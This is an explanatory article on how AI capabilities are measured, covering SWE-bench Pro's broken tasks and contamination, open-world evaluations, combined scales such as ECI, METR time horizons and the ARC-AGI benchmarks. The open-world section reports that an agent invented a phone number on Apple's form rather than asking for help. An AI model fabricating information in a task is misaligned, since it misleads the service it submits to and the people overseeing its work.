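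In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and in which it had found less contamination. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of those tasks too. A process led by AI agents classified 27.4% of them as broken, and human engineers classified 34.1% as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

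These figures imply that the best model passed many broken tasks. If 27.4% were broken, a model that solved all the sound ones would score 72.6%, which is 7.7 points below the actual record. Tests that checked too little could account for at most 4.1 of those points, because the agents found that fault in 4.1% of tasks. The model must have got the other 3.6 points on tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions. The same calculation with the human engineers' figures leaves 5 points to explain. Luck and good guesses may explain these passes, since some broken tasks are merely difficult, but memorization is an obvious possible explanation.

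OpenAI competes with the companies whose models it tested, but others have found similar problems. An outside audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* classified 15% to 24% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks as unsolvable, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that older benchmark "Flawed". According to Ganhotra, OpenAI and Anthropic have both used footnotes to their published coding scores to acknowledge signs of memorisation.

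No single benchmark has clearly taken over. Developers now use several, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and FrontierCode. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Experienced open-source maintainers write its grading criteria, which include whether the code works and whether they would accept it into a project. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the previous version scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new one, so the new version separates them much better. It would take an outside audit to show whether its criteria are fairer than the old hidden tests.

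### New questions, hidden questions and transcripts

New questions are the most direct remedy for contamination, since a model can't have been trained on questions written after its training ended, but they make scores harder to compare over time. If one model scores 70% on January's questions and another scores 74% on June's, the second model may be better or the June questions may be easier. Evaluators can partly solve this by running some unchanged models on both sets. If those models all score about 5 points higher in June, the June questions are probably easier by about that much. These extra runs cost more, and they become impossible if a company withdraws the older models.

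Evaluators can keep a hidden set of questions unchanged for longer, so they can give models released months apart the same test. Secrecy doesn't prevent saturation, as FrontierMath showed. It is also incomplete, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to a company's servers. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't check hidden questions for errors. Researchers found the faults in MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench because they could read the questions. Wohnig and colleagues propose a compromise in which evaluators publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers before a test and reveal some of them afterwards. Anyone could then confirm that the evaluators hadn't changed the revealed questions.

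Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. It would list the known faults, the hidden requirements and the checks for leaks, and give a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. This would improve comparisons with little extra work for anyone who had already done the audit. OpenAI reported how many SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken but did not publish the list, so other evaluators can't exclude those tasks and recalculate their scores.

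Evaluators can also read transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test, to find problems that a final score can't show, such as a model copying a solution from a project's history. Transcripts from long tasks may contain hundreds of millions of tokens, so people increasingly use other models to search them, and those models can miss things. Comparisons also become unfair if reviewers examine some models more closely than others, because removing suspicious successes from only one model's results lowers only that model's score.

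### Open-world evaluations

In May 2026 Kapoor and colleagues proposed that researchers study a few long, realistic tasks instead of scoring hundreds of short ones. In these "open-world evaluations", an agent usually works with real services or customers, and people may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers then analyse its transcripts in detail. The boundary with benchmarks isn't sharp, and some of the proposal's examples took place in isolated computer environments.

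Their own first experiment asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Benchmarks already test programming, so the experiment mainly tested whether the agent could handle the rest of the process, such as security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a technical fault and once because the agent had lost track of login details it had been given. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

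The transcripts contained information that a pass-or-fail score would have left out. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for help. The researchers had told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. The agent also found a way to check for Apple's reply that cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, which Apple's reviewers either missed or tolerated.

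Open-world evaluations are good at showing that something is possible. A benchmark can underestimate an agent that could do a job but gets stuck on a login screen, while in an open-world evaluation a person can help it past the screen. Kapoor and colleagues value the method mainly as an early warning, because abilities that are now expensive and need some human help may soon be cheap and common. App stores, for instance, may need to prepare for large numbers of apps submitted by agents.

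A single attempt at a task is a poor way to compare models. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. It would take about 80 attempts with each agent to reliably distinguish an 80% success rate from a 60% one. At $1,000 an attempt, that would cost about $160,000 for a single task. Different teams may also give agents different amounts of help, so they need to record what happened in each intervention and why. Even the same team can't repeat an experiment exactly, because websites and rules change, and a later agent may find a published account of how an earlier one succeeded.

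## Can many benchmarks be combined into one scale of ability?

Benchmarks saturate, leak into training data and contain errors, and each covers only part of what a model can do. Several organisations therefore combine many of them into one number per model. A combined scale can outlast any single test, and a flaw in one benchmark affects the result less when there are dozens of others. But one number is a fair summary only if the same models tend to do well on most of the benchmarks.

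### Why scores rise together

Psychologists noticed long ago that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and AI models show the same pattern on benchmarks. Factor analysis and related methods measure how strong this pattern is. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The general factor is the weighted combination of columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, and a second factor accounts for as much as possible of what remains.

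*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 179 models a single ability value, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. These values accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on benchmarks with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate how well a single value explains the scores, because the method estimates about 250 numbers from 1,324 scores, and each model's ability value is based partly on the same scores it is used to explain.

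Ho and colleagues also describe an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, in which two factors explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched their ability values. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because models that scored high on it were good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, a common profile among Anthropic's Claude models. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

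The share of variation in scores that one factor explains depends heavily on the sample of models. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a model's general level and a skill specific to that benchmark. In a sample of very weak to very strong models, the general level might have three times the standard deviation of the specific skills. Any two benchmarks would then correlate at 0.9, and the first factor would explain 91% of the variation on ten benchmarks. Among only the best models, the general level might vary half as much as the specific skills. On the same benchmarks, the correlation would then fall to 0.2 and the first factor's share to 28%.

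Real models are spread out in a similar way. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale, while the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another. A general factor is therefore much more useful for telling generations of models apart than for choosing between current rivals.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) fitted four abilities per model instead of one and predicted held-out scores much better. It named the abilities fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The test takers included groups of people as well as models, and most people find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard. Part of the improvement may therefore come from differences between people and models rather than among models.

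Only 6% of the lab's table contained scores. With so little data, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the lab added assumptions, for example that a new release in a model family probably improves on the previous one. No leading model had scores on the eight benchmarks that most purely define the fourth ability, so the fourth axis may reflect when people tested a model as much as what the model could do.

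### Item response theory

A simple average of scores is misleading when models take different tests, since 60% on a hard test may be better than 80% on an easy one. Psychologists faced the same problem with pupils who sat different exams. Item response theory solves it by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

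$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test taker's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and the slope $a$ determines how sharply the question separates weak test takers from strong ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

If two questions have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering the easier one correctly and a 27% chance of answering the harder one correctly. When a model's ability is unknown, an evaluator estimates it by finding the value that makes the model's actual answers most likely. If the model gets the easier question right and the harder one wrong, the probability of that result is 44% for an ability of 0, 53% for an ability of 1 and 26% for an ability of 3. The best estimate is 1. In practice the difficulties and slopes are also unknown, so a computer adjusts them and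 the abilities together until they fit the whole table of answers as well as possible.

Ability and difficulty enter the formula only as the gap between them. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, because doubling the abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes would not change the predictions either.

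### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho and colleagues predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. They had scores for only about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks, but models that have taken several tests link the rest together.

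Suppose models A and B take an easy benchmark and score 50% and 88%. If its difficulty is 0 and its slope is 1, A has a capability of 0 and B a capability of 2. B and C then take a hard benchmark with the same slope and score 12% and 50%. B's score implies that the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2 units above B's capability, at 4. C's capability is also 4, because a score of 50% means that capability equals difficulty. The evaluator can then place C 4 units above A, though they never took the same test, and predict that C would score about 98% on the easy benchmark.

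This result depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark's slope were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put C at 3, only 1 unit above B. The evaluator can find the slope only if at least two models have taken both tests, because the easy test then gives a known distance to compare with their scores on the hard one. Linking benchmarks is therefore least reliable where few models have taken both tests. This is often the case at the frontier, where the newest tests have few good scores. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of those tests.

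Epoch AI publishes the index on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It requires at least four benchmark results per model and runs some tests itself because developers may report only their best scores. A highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very good in its own field. The index also depends on which benchmarks are included. If someone split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, that benchmark would have about twice as much influence on the results, although the questions and answers would be the same.

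### A fixed set of weights

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index. It runs a chosen set of tests and takes a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives the category scores of one model, Mistral Large 4, on version 5.0:

| Category | Tests and their weights in the index | Mistral Large 4 |
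|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | 40.6 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% | 18.9 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% | 13.0 |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | 31.7 |

The average is 26.0, but it would be 29.0 if knowledge work had 40% of the weight and the other categories had 20% each. A company that wants help with office documents would get very different value from this model than one that wants help with physics, so the average is a poor guide for both.

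A point on this index has no constant meaning. Most of the tests contribute the percentage of tasks or questions a model gets right, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, based partly on comparisons between models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating and divides the result by 2,000 before including it. A model can therefore gain one index point by raising its AA-Briefcase rating by 133 or by completing about seven more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, but nothing in the method shows that these improvements are equal.

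Fixed weights are transparent, since anyone can see why a score changed, but saturated tests have to be replaced, and each replacement changes the scale. Version 4.0 dropped three tests that the best models had largely mastered, and GPT-5.2 then led with 51, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed another and shifted the weights towards agentic work. By August, Claude Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis's version 4.1.1 with 63. The rise from 51 to 63 reflects both better models and different tests. Version 5 was out by late October, when Lambert reviewed it.

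Such changes affect ECI less because it estimates the difficulty of each new test and keeps the old results. Every new result can still slightly shift its scores for older models.

### Order without equal steps

Hardt concluded that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring their ability. Critics of AI capability scales argue that combining benchmarks doesn't remove this limitation, so a scale may order models correctly without showing that one gap in ability is twice as large as another. Claims that progress is speeding up depend on the size of those gaps.

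Epoch AI describes ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This equal spacing comes from the logistic curve used to fit the scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but space them differently, which might change the measured speed of progress.

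New benchmarks add to the problem, because their designers write them to separate current models. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived later that year. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit these models especially well, also appeared then. If the newer tests were better at detecting improvement in these skills, some of the apparent acceleration came from the tests.

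Ho and colleagues also tried their detection method on simulated data in which progress was perfectly steady. It falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Such estimates now have practical consequences. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy defines AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress once overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR, the organisation known for its time-horizon graph, investigated this at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate as roughly twice the rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and reports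 a similar doubling on ECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Different scales of ability can put models in the same order but give different rates of progress. Suppose a company's models gained 15 ECI points in one year and 30 in the next. Measured in ECI points, progress was twice as fast in the second year. If each point in the second year represented half as much ability as a point in the first, progress was equally fast in both years. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can do. At that rate, the time horizon would grow about 8-fold in the first year and 64-fold in the second.

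Comparing developers over the same stretch of a scale avoids this difficulty. If one company takes twelve months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another takes six, the second is twice as fast on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. This comparison can't show whether the frontier is accelerating, because each advance at the frontier covers a stretch that no developer has covered before.

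### Hours of human work as a unit

METR tries to give the scale a natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version in use until mid-2026, which had 228 software-related tasks. To set each task's length, METR typically had about four engineers attempt it and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had too few valid times and used an expert's figure instead.

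Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are estimates for that model. The horizon is the task length at which $p$ is 50%, or $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it is 64 minutes. This model would complete 73% of 16-minute tasks and 27% of 256-minute tasks. For a user who needs an 80% success rate, the horizon is about 9 minutes.

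METR's calculation ignores how long the model takes, so the horizon is not the time for which a model can work alone. A model with a one-hour horizon probably solves some one-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having a 50% chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts by one model at one task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% they would expect if success depended only on the model and the task's length.

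An extra hour of task length need not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of METR's tasks directly and found that it hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve relating task length to difficulty also predicted held-out results better than a straight line did.

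They then plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's original graph. METR's method may therefore be measuring general success on its tasks, with hours as a convenient unit. Hours are more meaningful for software than for some other work. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which the time humans needed was a poor predictor of AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

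The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10% (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). Allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. But if faster engineers did METR's longer tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the easier ones, and the true growth could be faster. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

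Changing the tasks can alter the trend more. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold a year.

### When models outrun the tasks

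A horizon is hard to estimate when a model succeeds on nearly everything. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind METR's original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Suppose the longest tasks in a set are twenty 16-hour tasks, and a model's curve has the slope of 0.5 used above. If we calculated the horizon from those twenty tasks alone, 17 successes would give about 180 hours, 18 would give 340 and 19 would give 950. One more success could nearly double or triple the estimate, and the test would have no tasks long enough to check whether the curve still holds at such lengths.

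In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted in early 2026 that colleagues could create similar software tasks long enough to measure models through the end of the year. Other time-horizon tests have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* uses 37 benchmarks to estimate horizons for models that answer without first reasoning in words. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which made the usual curve fit less well.

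METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extended the measurement with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longest tasks in the previous set took people about 30 hours, so measuring a working week with that set would have required extrapolation. Many of the new task lengths are estimates, because having several engineers spend weeks on each task would be very expensive.

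The update also describes work that a time horizon of a working week doesn't capture. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon describes performance on a certain kind of task, usually software work with a checkable result, but news reports often omit that limit. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for example, described the earlier trend as AI "getting twice as good" about every seven months.

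### What the common factor might be

The general factor can help predict results that weren't used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues used ECI-style capability values to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The values explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks that had enough data. That is useful evidence, but both measures have risen steadily for years, so release date alone would also predict time horizons fairly well.

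Model size could also produce the common factor, just as it could produce the overlap between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Within each of three families of Llama models, the models differed in size but shared a training method. Each tenfold increase in training computation raised capability by about 0.39 units on average, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A researcher can remove the effect of size statistically. If two benchmarks correlate at $r_{xy}$ and correlate with size at $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$, the correlation that remains among models of equal size is

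$$\frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with each other and each correlates at 0.85 with model size, their correlation after controlling for size is only 0.28. But a low figure wouldn't prove that general ability doesn't exist. Larger models may do better on many tests because size gives them an ability that all the tests require. In that case, controlling for size would also remove the effect of the ability the researcher was looking for.

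Size can't fully explain rising scores. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5) with no increase in training computation. Some of those methods may have improved an ability that many tasks share, while others may have taught models the subjects and formats of popular benchmarks, which developers work on at the same time. "Claudiness" is a sign that training priorities affect scores, since it separates models by what their developers seem to have emphasised.

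Training experiments could distinguish these explanations better than another analysis of published scores. A developer could take identical copies of a partly trained model and train one further on mathematics, another on law, and a third on the same amount of general text. If the mathematics training also improved legal work and unfamiliar tasks, that would be good evidence for a shared ability. If each kind of training helped only its own subject, a rising index would mostly mean that developers were training for many subjects at once, making it a much weaker guide to performance on work that nobody had trained for.

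## Can a test measure the ability to learn something new?

Combined scales of ability still consist of tests that developers can train for. Measuring how well a model learns is another way to find out how it will handle unfamiliar work. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is the best-known proposal of this kind. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge of the task into a program or by training the program on as much data as they like. For example, a program that plays chess better than anyone may be unable to learn draughts.

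Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither they nor their developers knew about in advance. By this definition, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

### Chollet's formula

The formula depends on algorithmic complexity, $H(s)$, the length of the shortest program that produces a string of data $s$. A solution to a task is also a program, so it has a length too. $H(s_1|s_2)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s_1$ when given $s_2$ as input, so it measures how much of $s_1$ is missing from $s_2$.

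Take the shortest program that performs a task well enough. Chollet measures the following as fractions of that program's length:

- Priors, $P$, are the part of the solution that the system contains before it practises.
- Experience, $E$, is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice. Repeated information counts again if the system failed to absorb it earlier.
- Generalisation difficulty, $GD$, is the part that is still missing from the starting system and the simplest program that handles the practice material perfectly. It is zero if the test is just more of the same.

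The intelligence of a system over a scope, meaning a chosen set of tasks, is then

$$I = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\omega\,\theta \sum_C p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the skill level that counts as good enough, and $\omega$ is the value placed on reaching it. The sum covers every course of practice $C$ that would bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability $p_C$.

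Suppose the shortest solution to a new game is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 200 of those bits, gets 400 from practice and has to supply the other 400 itself. Its ratio is $0.4/(0.2+0.4) \approx 0.67$. System B also starts with 200 bits but learns more slowly and needs 700 bits of experience to reach the same level, so its ratio is $0.4/(0.2+0.7) \approx 0.44$. System C's developers built 900 bits of the solution into it. At most 100 can be missing, so its ratio can't exceed $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, even if it plays better than the other two.

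Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no program can find the length of the shortest description of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for a string that takes at least a million bits to describe, and print the first one it found. But that short program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The formula also requires a value for every task and a probability for every course of practice. Chollet offers it as a guide to designing tests and accepts that other definitions may be valid in other contexts.

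*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. In practice, a hospital would usually prefer a model that already knows medicine to one that could learn it quickly. Tests of learning are therefore most useful for predicting performance on work that is new to the model, and can't replace tests of the skills people need now.

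### Universal intelligence

Chollet was partly responding to the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

$\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the intelligence of agent $\pi$. The sum covers every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same quantity that Chollet writes as $H$. Simple environments therefore count most. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth.

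Legg and Hutter's formula is impossible to compute for the same reason as Chollet's, but it treats built-in knowledge differently. Suppose one agent knows how to win a game from the start and another has to learn. Legg and Hutter's formula gives the first agent at least as high a score, because the second may lose reward while it learns. In Chollet's formula, the first agent's built-in knowledge lowers its score.

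They also disagree about which tasks should count. Legg and Hutter want one scale for every possible agent. Chollet recommends the tasks that people can learn. He thinks a measure of intelligence needs a chosen scope, because even human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Using people as the reference also makes a test practical, because they can show that a task is learnable and how much practice it takes.

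### A puzzle from ARC-AGI-1

Chollet put these ideas into practice in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and its output, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

One of the puzzles in Chollet's paper involves a red object and a blue one. In a simplified version, red starts to the left of blue in the first example, with three empty cells between them. In the output, red has moved right until it touches blue. In the second example, red starts two cells above blue and moves down until they touch. The rules "move right" and "move three cells" fit only the first example, but "move red towards blue until they touch" fits both. If the test grid shows red below blue with five empty cells between them, the solver has to produce the whole output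 grid, with red five cells higher and everything else unchanged, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

Solving this requires the idea that objects move as wholes and affect each other by touching, but no vocabulary or school knowledge. Some developmental psychologists think people are born with this idea. ARC also uses small numbers, simple geometry and the idea of pursuing a goal. Psychologists call these basic assumptions Core Knowledge.

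The benchmark tries to hold priors and experience constant, rather than measure them, by assuming only Core Knowledge and giving everyone the same few examples. The score is the share of puzzles solved, so it indicates learning ability only if the solver hasn't practised on similar puzzles. Chollet saw that people might find shortcuts. He also noted that nobody had measured the puzzles' generalisation difficulty or checked whether success on them predicted success at anything else.

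### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1 lasted longer than most benchmarks. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-4o, for example, scored 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained the version tested on the public training puzzles.

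ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but required solvers to combine several rules, apply them in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about five minutes on a puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the original. The new puzzles set AI back a long way, but only for about a year and a half:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
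| November 2025 | Contest winner (NVARC) | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner (Yi-Chia Chen) | 91.25% |

The o3 result comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025), the Opus result from ARC Prize, and the GPT-6.2 Astra result from ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. The contest entries aren't directly comparable with the rest, because they ran on limited hardware without internet access and were scored on a separate set of private puzzles. NVARC spent only $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

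ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper scores a level by comparing the number of actions the AI took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

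$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An AI that beats the baseline can score slightly above 100% on that level, but its total for a game can't exceed the share of the game it completed. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

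This scoring brings the test closer to Chollet's definition, because the number of actions is a rough measure of how much experience the AI needed. The score still doesn't account for priors. It also doesn't measure computation, since the AI can think for any length of time between moves.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, which was the requirement for including it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. The other 110 games are private and deliberately harder. Half of them are "semi-private", which means that ARC Prize uses them to test companies' models over the internet, at a small risk of leaks.

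### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. An AI that matched the human baseline on just the first of five levels in every game would have scored 6.7%, so the models were failing almost completely. By September, one had almost a perfect score:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
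| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The GPT-6 Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Mowshowitz gives a slightly lower figure, 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

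With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra also beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, using about half as many actions on average. The baseline is the median among players who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Once leading models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, because even a model that finished a game might need much more exploration.

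The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for the earlier benchmarks, found that some systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Whether a system counts as an efficient learner can therefore depend on whether efficiency is measured in actions or dollars.

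### What the two harnesses do

GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points when ARC Prize changed the harness, the software around the model. Like other reasoning models, it produces private reasoning before each move. The standard harness discards this reasoning after the move, so the model has to rely on the notes it wrote down. According to OpenAI, in July the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model could lose track of its earlier moves as well as the reasons for them.

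The provider adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. It also uses compaction, which summarises the record when it gets too long instead of cutting off the beginning. OpenAI uses both features in its own products. In its experiment on the public games, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced the text the model generated to a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger gain.

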